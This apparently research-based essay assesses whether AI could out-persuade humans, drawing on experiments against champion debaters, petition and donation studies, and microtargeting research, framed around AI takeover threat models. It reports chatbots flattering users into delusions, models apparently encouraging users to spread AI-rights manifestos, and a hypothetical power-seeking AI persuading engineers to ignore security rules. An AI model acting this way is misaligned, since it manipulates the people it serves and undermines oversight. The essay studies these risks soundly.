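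Harming a vulnerable user is very different from getting someone to carry out a plan, so these cases don't prove that chatbots can already recruit followers, although some people who expect an AI takeover think they do. Aum's members released sarin because Asahara told them to. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, so they encourage one person's grand idea about physics and another's suspicions about his neighbours. This can be disastrous for those people, but thousands of people with separate delusions are no use to anyone who wants them to carry out a particular plan.

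There is some evidence of people acting on a chatbot's behalf. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, many users who had become attached to it protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. However, customers often protest when a company withdraws something they love. In September 2025, the blogger Adele Lopez collected cases of people who had posted manifestos for AI rights, or text meant to recreate a chatbot's personality on other systems, apparently with the chatbot's encouragement. Her examples came from online forums, so they can't be used to estimate how common this is. There is also no good evidence that the models were pursuing a plan.

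In January 2026 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published an attempt to measure something closer to obedience. Its researchers used an AI system to classify about 1.5 million conversations. About one in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality. About one in 6,000 had a severe potential to lead the user to act against their own values, for example by sending a message written by the chatbot without first making it their own. These figures suggest that people let a chatbot direct their actions less often than their beliefs, but they are estimates of risk, and in most cases the researchers couldn't see what the user did next.

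Heavy chatbot use resembles the last stages of conversion that Lofland and Stark described. The user spends hours a day with a sympathetic companion and may see less of other people. A chatbot company can also take on more users just by adding computers, whereas the Unification Church needed at least one member to look after each guest. But a chatbot usually has no community for the user to join, and it cannot stop him from asking someone else. Brooks began to recover when he described his theory to a rival chatbot, Google's Gemini, and got the answer that it was almost certainly false.

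## Is AI more persuasive than the best humans?

Researchers have run several large randomised experiments on how persuasive chatbots are since late 2024. These experiments are better evidence than stories about individual users, and they bear on the objection's second premise, that a human-level AI would persuade people no better than skilled humans do.

Much of this evidence comes from Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with ordinary people, professional canvassers and champion debaters. The models were more persuasive on average than every human group. They lost this advantage only when the researchers made them write as slowly and briefly as a person does.

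### A contest with champion debaters

The participants were members of an online survey panel who earned about £12 an hour. Each participant first rated a policy proposal for Britain on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then matched the participant at random, in real time, with an AI model or a human persuader waiting online. The pair exchanged text messages, typically for about 14 minutes, and the participant rated the proposal again. Because the matching was live, humans and AI models argued with the same kind of people under the same rules. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

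The control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics, in case a pleasant chat alone made people more agreeable. The effects below are differences in final ratings between people who talked to a persuader and the control group.

The researchers worked unusually hard to find good human persuaders. They held a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the top tenth. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the ten policy positions for the contest, picking those they expected to argue best. The top performer in each group, except the ordinary people, won £1,000.

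| Persuader | Number | Preparation | Average effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 further hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
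| AI models | 6 | Instructions to argue with facts | 13.9 |

The figure for AI covers the experiments with ordinary people, tournament winners and debaters. Including the later experiment with canvassers lowers it by about a point. With either figure, the AI models were roughly twice as persuasive as the canvassers and at least 4 points ahead of the debaters.

Hackenburg and colleagues also counted how many people changed sides. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group. Some of those who switched may have been only slightly opposed at the start.

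None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's, so the group averages don't appear to hide an exceptional human who outperformed it. The highest individual estimate was 9.9 points. The debaters held only about 18 conversations each before coaching, too few to measure one person's effect precisely, but the differences between people in the same group seem to have been small, typically under a point.

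This gives some support to Gietelink Oldenziel's view that persuasion has a low skill ceiling. Even with years of competitive debating, research and prize money, the debaters beat ordinary people from the survey panel by less than 4 points. But the AI models beat the debaters by several points, so the best humans had not reached the limit of persuasion. On that narrower point, Alexander's comparison with the Athenian who has only seen mild winters looks right.

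### When the AI had to slow down

A debater's typical reply was 54 words long and took about a minute and a half. The AI models answered almost instantly, with 294 words on average. The researchers tried to close this gap on both the human and AI sides.

First, 43 of the debaters received a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance.

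Slowing the AI down worked much better. The researchers limited its messages to about 50 words and delayed each one by about 92 seconds. The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Participants exchanged as many messages with the slowed AI as with the fast one, so the fast AI's lead did not come just from keeping people in the conversation.

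Hackenburg and colleagues think throughput matters because it lets the AI make more factual claims. The fast AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Participants rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned from it, but only about 7 points lower on how well they felt it understood them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effects.

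The evidence that speed and length matter is strong, because the researchers assigned them at random. The evidence about claims is weaker, because nobody randomised the number of claims separately from the number of words. One comparison also counts against claims as the explanation. After coaching, the debaters made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase that implies a total of between four and five. The slowed AI made more than twice that many and was no more persuasive. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or the debaters were doing something else well.

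The experiments also can't show why more claims would persuade more people. Each claim might add a little to the effect, or a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that appeals to a particular person. People might also treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong.

The slowed AI, limited to human speed and length, was about as persuasive as a well-prepared champion debater, which is roughly what the objection's second premise predicts. But a real AI would have no reason to keep to those limits, and here writing faster and at greater length added about 4 points to the AI's effect in each conversation.

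### Does it matter whether the claims are true?

False claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up when a larger share of the claims was inaccurate (correlation 0.05). They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

This fits poorly with Mercier's theory that people check what they hear, though participants had little to lose by being wrong about a national policy, and few people can check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour. An earlier experiment gave people a reason to be careful. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) asked people to take a quiz while a partner tried to talk them into right or wrong answers. The most accurate quiz takers won a £10 bonus, and all of them knew that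 their partner's advice might be unhelpful. The AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet still steered more people to wrong answers than human persuaders did, which reduced the quiz takers' earnings. It was also better at steering people to right answers. The human persuaders could win the same bonus but had no special training.

### What makes one model more persuasive than another?

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured what makes some models more persuasive than others. They had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Talking to a model shifted opinions 41 to 52% more than reading a 200-word message by the same model.

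Larger models were more persuasive, but the gains shrank quickly. Among all the models, each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training added about 1.6 points:

gain in points ≈ 1.59 × log10(increase in computing power)

A hundredfold increase in computing power would add 3.2 points, and adding 5 points would take about a 1,400-fold increase. These estimates may overstate the gains for the most advanced models, because size had no clear effect among models that had been through companies' own final training.

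Post-training, the final stage of training, teaches a model how to behave in conversation, and it affected persuasiveness more than model size did. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, although the two were thought to be the same size. The researchers also trained a second model, on 56,000 conversations, to predict which replies would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the most promising. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. So people outside the leading AI companies can build an effective AI persuader without a huge computer.

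Persuasiveness also depended on the instructions a model received. Telling a model to use facts and evidence produced an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to imitate deep canvassing, a method of listening and swapping stories that has worked for human canvassers, was less effective than telling it only to be persuasive. This may be partly because a chatbot has no personal experiences to share.

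More persuasion tended to come with less accuracy. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but only 62% were when the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of the study, said in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that a model that runs out of good evidence starts resorting to weaker claims.

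Single messages leave much less room for improvement. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, tested 720 messages by 24 models on almost 26,000 people. The average message shifted opinions by 5.77 points, about as much as one written by a human, according to Bocconi University, where one of the researchers works. A model ten times larger than the biggest in the study might shift opinions by less than one additional point. Larger models did better only because they more often stayed on topic and made sense. Once a model could do that reliably, extra size hardly helped.

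These results partly fit the suggestion that persuasion is more limited with mass audiences than in private conversation. The effect of a written message to everyone seems to level off at about the human standard, while a conversation can go well beyond it. But a large supply of facts added several points to the models' effect and information about the participant added less than one, so the models did not succeed by working out what each person secretly wanted, as Lyndon Johnson is supposed to have done.

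Even the advantage of facts may depend on the model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave four models the same instruction to use information and found no overall benefit. The instruction seemed to help three of the models slightly, but with GPT-4.1 the share of people a conversation won over fell from 17 percentage points to 13. They tested only two issues, far fewer than the 707 in the *Science* study, but the result is a reason not to assume that more facts always make AI more persuasive.

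### Presidents and prime ministers

Human campaigners change people's opinions on policy more easily than their votes, and the same seems to be true of AI. Hause Lin and colleagues tested this in three national elections and published the results in *Nature* in December 2025. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in the same journal. Similar experiments followed in Canada and Poland.

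The effects in the United States were small. Smithsonian Magazine reports that, on a 100-point scale, Trump supporters moved almost 4 points towards Harris after talking to a model that favoured her, and Harris supporters moved a little over 2 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland the shifts averaged about 10 points. The largest shifts were among 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, according to Scientific American.

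Kalla and Broockman found that human campaigns have trouble persuading people who have already picked a side, and AI seems to have the same trouble. Models that argued about policy were more persuasive than models that argued about a candidate's personality.

In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on both December papers, Argyle (2025) judged AI to be a "very good, but likely not superhuman" persuader on the average political issue. That was reasonable at the time, since neither study had compared AI with skilled humans in conversation. The contest with the debaters has since superseded her judgement on policy opinions, but it may still be right for presidential candidates, because nobody has published a similar contest with human experts trying to change votes.

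### Getting people to act

An AI seeking power would need to change what people do, not just how they answer a survey, so the 2026 contest ended with an experiment on donations. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. The canvassers and an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, each tried to persuade participants to give the charity some of a £1 bonus they had just earned.

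Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21p and the canvassers raised it by 7p. The AI got more people to donate and got larger donations from those who did. The three-to-one ratio is rough, because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5p to 12p, but the AI's lead of about 15p is much larger than chance would explain. The result is impressive because the canvassers raise money for a living, but they were probably more used to doing it in person, and it is easier to give away a £1 bonus than to sign up for a monthly payment.

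AI models also had large effects when they asked people to sign petitions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with almost 15,000 British adults, in which AI models asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

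The approaches that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition, but it was the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign, raising the signing rate by 16 percentage points. A mixture of all the strategies did best, raising it by 24 points. Across models and strategies, the effect on support had almost no correlation with the effect on signing.

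The test for a correlation was not very sensitive, because it compared only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, and the effects on signing in the second experiment were all fairly similar. But Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the AI changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did, so it was persuading and mobilising different people.

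The AI beat the debaters at changing opinions, apparently by supplying more information, but information did little to produce extra petition signatures, so the result may not generalise to getting people to act. In the donation experiment, an AI did beat professionals at getting people to act, but that is a single experiment with one charity. The petition experiments did not compare the AI with human persuaders.

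### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the people from their contest. About two-thirds of those who had discussed policy answered the same questions again, a median of ten months after their conversation. The table shows the effects, in points, for the conversations that the new survey covered.

| Persuader | Straight after the conversation | 5 to 10 months later | 95% confidence interval for the later effect |
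|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

About 14% of the AI's effect remained, while the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The AI was still ahead by 1.5 points (interval 0.5 to 2.4). After four and a half months, participants received another £1 and could choose again how much to donate. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

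The effect decays less over shorter follow-ups. In the *Science* study, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the election experiments, about a third remained some weeks later, according to PsyPost. Together, the studies suggest that most of the effect disappears within weeks and a little lasts much longer, though they used different models and issues.

A two-point effect after most of a year is small, but it is large for one text conversation. Its persistence also makes it unlikely that participants changed their ratings only to be polite to the researchers, since politeness would hardly last that long. The decay would be a serious problem for an AI that needed a loyal following, unless repeated conversations sustained the effect, which these experiments did not test.

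### Who and what the experiments left out

The contest included no politicians, experienced salespeople or professional negotiators, so the AI did not necessarily beat the best humans. World champion debaters are very good at producing arguments quickly, but they usually try to impress judges rather than win over the person they are arguing with. Canvassers do work that is closer to the task, but those in the contest did worse than the debaters.

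Everyone also communicated by text, the medium that suits an AI best. The humans couldn't use their voices or faces, and the software stopped them from pasting in prepared answers or typing while they waited for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, which suggests that hiding their faces didn't handicap the humans much. Those studies don't cover long in-person negotiations, where a person's reputation and standing matter more.

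The persuaders and their audience were strangers. The most successful human recruiters in the history of cults and of the Nazi party recruited friends, relatives and colleagues, often over months. An AI that is more persuasive than a stranger typing might still be less persuasive than a friend or relative. It might also become something like a friend to the people who talk to it every day. A 14-minute experiment can't test either possibility.

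Participants had signed up for a paid study, and in the election experiments they also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effects could differ outside the laboratory.

Almost any persuader has a large effect in such surveys. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a video of under a minute in which a human argued for an immigration policy raised support for it by 13.5 percentage points, and the AI models raised it by 20. No ordinary campaign advertisement has an effect like that in a real general election. Canvassers in the 2026 contest shifted opinions by 6.9 points, while Kalla and Broockman put the effect of real personal contact late in a general election at about 0.6 points. The AI's 13.9 points should therefore be compared with the 6.9 points for canvassers in the same kind of survey, which makes the AI about twice as persuasive. Comparing it with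 the 0.6 would wrongly make the AI seem more than twenty times as persuasive as a canvasser. If the twofold ratio held in real canvassing, which nobody has tested, the AI would win over roughly one voter in a hundred.

The stakes were low as well. Participants gave up pennies, a signature or a weakly held opinion about policy. An AI seeking power might ask an engineer to ignore a security rule or a minister to hand over a budget, and both would have far more reason to be suspicious. AI is clearly more persuasive than skilled humans in text conversations about policy, but a defender of the objection can still say that nobody has shown this for requests that require the listener to give up a great deal.

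### How AI companies treat the risk

The leading developers disagree about whether persuasion is among the most serious dangers of AI. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which capabilities need special safeguards. Earlier versions tracked persuasion, but the April 2025 version removed it and tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Shyam Krishna, a policy researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now deal with persuasion through its rules on how people may use its models, or regard it as a matter for society and regulators.

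Five months later, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added a category for "harmful manipulation", which covers models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) still described this category as exploratory. The April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* lists manipulation under misuse, alongside weapons and hacking. The framework's section on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims of its own, covers a model's stealth and situational awareness but has no capability level for manipulation.

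## Does tailoring a message to each person make it stronger?

Many people who worry about AI persuasion expect its main advantage to be personalisation, with the AI choosing a different argument for each person, perhaps using what it learned in earlier conversations. Campaigns already do something similar, called microtargeting, when they tailor messages to groups of voters using data on their age, politics or interests.

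Tailoring can only help if people differ in which message persuades them most, and if the persuader can predict how they differ. Suppose a campaigner has two arguments for a new railway, one about jobs and one about clean air. If the jobs argument works better on everyone, he should use it on everyone, and knowing more about his listeners won't help. If it works better on only half of them, he needs some way to tell which half in order to benefit from tailoring.

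People may not differ this much in how they respond to a message. Democrats, Republicans and independents started with different views of the candidates, but the presidential advertisements that Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested moved them by similar amounts.

### The most that tailoring could add

Suppose a persuader has ten messages, and their effects on any one person vary with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If the effects follow a bell curve, the best message's effect will be, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. A persuader who knew exactly how every message would affect every person would therefore gain about 1.5 points by always choosing the best one. With a hundred messages, the gain would be about 2.5 points, only one point more.

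Real persuaders have to guess. If r is the correlation between the effects they predict and the true ones, σ is the standard deviation, and m is the advantage of the best message in standard deviations (1.54 for ten messages), then

gain = r × σ × m

With a correlation of 0.3, the gain from ten messages falls from 1.5 points to about 0.5.

Even this overstates the value of knowing each person, because some messages are better for nearly everyone, and a campaign can find those by ordinary testing. Suppose half of the variance in effects comes from these shared differences between messages, and the other half depends on the person. The best single message for everyone gains 1.1 points over the average message, and perfect tailoring gains 1.5, so tailoring adds less than half a point. If the persuader's predictions about the personal half correlate at 0.3 with the truth, tailoring adds only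 about 0.05 points.

All these gains grow in proportion to the standard deviation, so if it were 5 points instead of 1, the gains would be five times as large. Nobody can measure this variation directly, because a researcher can't show someone ten messages and erase their memory of each before showing the next. Experimenters instead compare groups who receive tailored messages with groups who receive untailored ones.

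### Advertisements matched to personality

The best-known evidence for tailoring comes from Facebook advertising. In *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) ran three field studies that reached more than 3.5 million people. They guessed users' personalities from the pages those users had liked, then showed them advertisements written for the same personality or a different one. In one study, a cosmetics advertisement for extroverts showed a woman dancing in a crowd, while the version for introverts was quieter. Advertisements that matched people's personalities got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or standard ones.

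The absolute gains were tiny. The cosmetics campaign reached about 3.1 million people and produced 390 purchases, or about one for every 8,000 people. A 50% increase therefore means roughly one extra purchase for every 20,000 people who saw a matching advertisement. That might be worthwhile for a large retailer, but it is little evidence that tailored advertisements have power over individual customers.

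Three critics pointed out in a letter to the journal that the studies also did not randomly assign users to advertisements. For each advertisement, Facebook separately picks the users it expects to respond. The people who saw a matching advertisement may therefore have been keener shoppers than those who saw a mismatched one, and some people may have seen both. Matz and her colleagues replied that the lack of random assignment was extremely unlikely to produce the same pattern in several studies with different methods. They encouraged other researchers to repeat the tests with Facebook's newer tools for comparing advertisements.

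Platforms' comparison tests may not solve this problem, because they can still send different advertisements to different kinds of user, according to a study described by the American Marketing Association (2025). The tests can help an advertiser choose what to run on the same platform, but they cannot support the same causal conclusions as a randomised experiment.

Survey studies avoid this problem because the researchers control who sees what. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, ChatGPT wrote advertisements for different personalities. When an iPhone advertisement was aimed at extroverts, people one standard deviation higher in extroversion were willing to pay about $33 more for the phone. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports four British studies in which a total of about 2,850 participants each rated ten political advertisements.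 They rated those that matched their personality as slightly more persuasive. Three later studies, in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that matching advertisements were still more persuasive when people were warned about the targeting.

However, people can call an advertisement persuasive without changing their minds. The British researchers defend their measure by citing a meta-analysis in which such ratings correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions. A correlation of that size means the ratings account for only about 17% of the variation in what people think or intend to do.

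### Choosing from advertisements that already work

Ben Tappin and colleagues tested tailoring on political attitudes in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023). They showed a set of real advertisements to a large sample and used machine learning to find which worked best on which kinds of people. They then showed each new participant the advertisement the model predicted would work best on them, the one that had worked best overall, or one chosen at random.

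When all the advertisements were about the same policy, tailoring beat the other two methods by an average of 70% or more. This is probably the strongest evidence that microtargeting can change political opinions, but most of the advantage came from one of the two policies tested. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that targeting people by one attribute worked as well as targeting them by several. So knowing one thing about each person, such as which party they supported, was as useful as having a detailed profile.

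In a second experiment, the model could also choose which issue to raise with each person. This time the researchers found no evidence that tailoring was better than showing everyone the same well-tested advertisement, according to a passage quoted by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Tailoring was better than using untested advertisements. A campaign that has never tested its advertisements could therefore gain a lot from a microtargeting project, mostly from the testing.

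Testing matters because people are bad at predicting what will persuade others. Among the 617 advertisements in the campaigns' own tests that Hewitt and colleagues analysed, some worked better than others, but common theories of persuasion did little to predict which. The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, suggests that campaign staff choose what works on people like themselves, who tend to be younger and more political than swing voters. If professionals struggle to pick the best advertisement for the whole public, it must be even harder to pick the best one for each person.

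### What GPT-4 did with a profile

A language model can write a new message for each person instead of choosing from a fixed set. This seemed to help a great deal in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 Americans debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant debated either another participant or GPT-4, and some opponents received a short profile with the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics.

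When GPT-4 had a profile of the person it was debating, the odds that the person came to agree more with it were 81% higher than for people debating a human who had no profile. When GPT-4 had no profile, the odds were 22% higher than in the same comparison group, which could easily be chance. Humans did slightly worse with a profile than without one, though this could also be chance. They also had no extra time to think about how to use the profile.

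The headline figure of 81% compares GPT-4 with a profile to a human without one, so it does not isolate the effect of personalisation. Compared with GPT-4 without a profile, GPT-4 with one had about 1.5 times the odds, on the published figures. The p-value was 0.04, from about 150 debates in each group, so the result is suggestive but could be a fluke. GPT-4's style was much the same with and without a profile, and the researchers suspect that it raised different issues instead.

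Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, ran a much larger test with 8,587 Americans. GPT-4 wrote messages of about 200 words, each on one of four issues. For some people it had a correct profile with one to nine attributes, such as age, religion and party. For others it had a deliberately wrong profile or none at all. The table gives the effect on support in percentage points, compared with people who read no message.

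| Issue | No profile | Correct profile | Wrong profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

On average, the messages written without a profile did best, but their lead over the correctly tailored ones could be due to chance. A rough confidence interval, calculated from the published p-value, puts the effect of tailoring between a loss of 3.6 points and a gain of 0.9. A gain of much more than a point is therefore unlikely, but the experiment does not show that tailoring makes messages less persuasive. Profiles with nine attributes worked no better than profiles with one.

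GPT-4 may have tailored its messages badly. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that it might lack accurate information about what particular groups think, or that it might write stereotyped messages because it treats every Democrat as the typical Democrat. They also accept that the most persuasive argument for a policy may depend little on the audience. Teeny and Matz warned against treating the result as proof that AI can't personalise effectively, and Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*. They had tested one model with one set of instructions, and they expected later experiments to find some advantage from tailoring.

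In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues also found that tailored messages did about as well as general ones. They ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 people and another on politics in schools with 1,819. GPT-4 always argued against the participant's existing view, using either a general message, a message based on a detailed personal profile, or one of two kinds of conversation. The messages and conversations mostly moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points.

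These experiments could reliably detect a difference of about 1.5 points or more, which is about half the effect of the messages themselves, since they moved people by only about 3 points. A tailored message could therefore have been a quarter more effective than a general one without the researchers noticing.

Hackenburg and colleagues' *Science* study was large enough to detect smaller gains. The researchers told some models about the participant's background or initial opinion. They also trained models on personalised conversations, and trained a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. Personalisation still added less than one point. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a small effect compared with changes to the model's training or instructions.

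The results fit a gain from tailoring of between zero and one point. Salvi and colleagues' result suggests a larger gain, but their experiment was the smallest. Two other comparisons suggest that AI doesn't need tailoring to write well. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), AI donation appeals beat human ones across different levels of personalisation. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), AI advertisements tailored to personality only matched human-written ones, while AI advertisements based on general principles of persuasion beat the human-written ones.

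### The Reddit experiment

In the most realistic and least ethical test, between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used AI accounts to post more than 1,000 comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They did not ask users or moderators for consent. Some accounts used invented personal histories, and one claimed to be a rape victim. For some comments, the researchers first used a second model to estimate the original poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts.

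Users can award a comment a "delta" for changing their view. In a draft the researchers circulated, AI comments tailored to the user earned a delta 18% of the time, and AI comments written without any information about the user earned one 17% of the time, so tailoring made almost no difference. Ordinary human comments earned one about 3% of the time. People often cite the gap between 18% and 3% as evidence for the power of personalisation, but that gap also includes the difference between AI and human comments.

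The comparison with humans is also weak, because the researchers did not randomly assign posts to human and AI commenters. The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, and after an outcry the researchers decided not to publish. No journal has reviewed the work, and the figures should carry little weight.

### Why do the studies disagree?

Much of the disagreement depends on what researchers compare a tailored message with. In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, correctly tailored messages did 1.7 points better than wrongly tailored ones and 1.4 points worse than untailored ones. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the averages show how the same messages could appear to succeed or fail depending on the comparison. Studies of personality often compare a matching advertisement with a mismatched one, such as an advertisement written for extroverts but shown to introverts.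 This shows whether the match matters, but a campaign that knows nothing about its audience would send everyone its best general advertisement, which is much harder to beat than a mismatched one.

The effect of tailoring also depends on the outcome being measured. A picture of a party may get extroverts to click on an ad, and those who already wanted a lipstick may buy one, without having to change their minds. A political message has to overcome an opinion the person already holds. Tailoring could plausibly help more with attention than with persuasion, in which case the studies of clicks and the studies of attitudes could both be right.

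Personality may also be more useful than age or party, as Salvi and colleagues expect. But Tappin's team did well using a single attribute and measured results, while GPT-4 did no better with up to nine attributes than with none. Good evidence about which message works on a group seems to help more than a longer description of the person.

Another reason to expect a small gain from a profile in conversations is that a chatbot without one can still answer the objections a person raises. So the conversations without profiles in the *Science* study were already partly tailored. The experiment measured what background information added to that, and people may have already told the chatbot the most useful things.

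### What did Cambridge Analytica achieve?

Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, is the usual example of successful microtargeting. It obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users through a personality quiz app, mostly without their knowledge. The company worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and claimed it could predict voters' personalities and tailor messages to them.

Nobody has shown that this changed any votes. The company published no comparison with similar voters it had not targeted, and Trump's victory doesn't show how people would have voted without its work. Its executives conceded in 2017 that they had not used personality profiles in his campaign, though they had used them earlier for Ted Cruz, who lost the Republican nomination. Aleksandr Kogan, the academic who collected the data, later said that his predictions were far more likely to get all five of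 a person's traits wrong than all five right. Britain's data regulator investigated the company and reported in 2020 that it had mostly used common methods, and that some of the company's staff had doubted their accuracy.

The Stanford Graduate School of Business quotes Michal Kosinski, a researcher on the 2017 Facebook study, as saying that this kind of targeting is effective. But he never worked for the company, and he based his claim on his own research, not on any measurement of what the company did. The scandal is therefore very poor evidence of how much a company could change people's opinions, though it is good evidence of how easily one could take their data.

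### An assistant that knows its user for months

The best reply to the disappointing results is that these persuaders knew very little about the people they addressed. Millions of people share a voter's age, religion and party. A personal AI assistant might know that its user has just quarrelled with his brother, is behind on the rent and suspects his boss of lying to him. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) reports that models can do what its title describes, so the assistant would not need to ask about his politics. Recruiters for religious movements have done best with people they already knew, and an assistant might gain some of the same advantages.

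Researchers have barely tested this. The closest randomised trials measure how people feel about a chatbot and how they use its advice, not whether it could change their opinions. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations for one group, a profile from a long survey for another, and neither for a third.

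People noticed the personalisation, but it did not make them feel closer to the chatbot or accept more of its impossible suggestions in a task about unusual uses for a household object. The group whose chatbot remembered them accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions and revealed personal information at a faster rate. These results were exploratory, came from many comparisons, and could be due to chance. In the first session, people with a personalised chatbot were less inclined to take its advice, though the gap narrowed over the week. All three groups felt closer to the chatbot over time, so repeated contact mattered more than personalisation.

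A longer trial found something similar. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot about either politics or their emotional lives for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Giving the chatbot access to earlier conversations had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it. According to Akbulut and colleagues, it did make people see the chatbot more as a friend than a tool.

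Making the chatbot act warmer and more interested in a relationship had clearer effects. People who talked to these versions were 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when the conversations ended, and they relied on the chatbot slightly more. But people in every group felt less understood by the chatbot as the month went on. Four weeks of short conversations did not create a bond like the one between a recruit and an old friend, at least with the 2024 model that Kirk and colleagues used.

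Research on repeated persuasion is only beginning. *Talk2AI* (2026) is a dataset of persuasive conversations between AI and 770 Italian adults, who took part in four waves and answered questions about persuasion after each session. It should help researchers find out whether the effects build up or wear off. *MERIT* (2026) describes a persuasive agent designed to interact with the same person over several years. Its memory records earlier conversations, how much the person currently trusts it, which strategies have worked on them and what concessions they have made. Because the system adapts to personas, it shows how one might build such a persuader but not how well it would work on real people.

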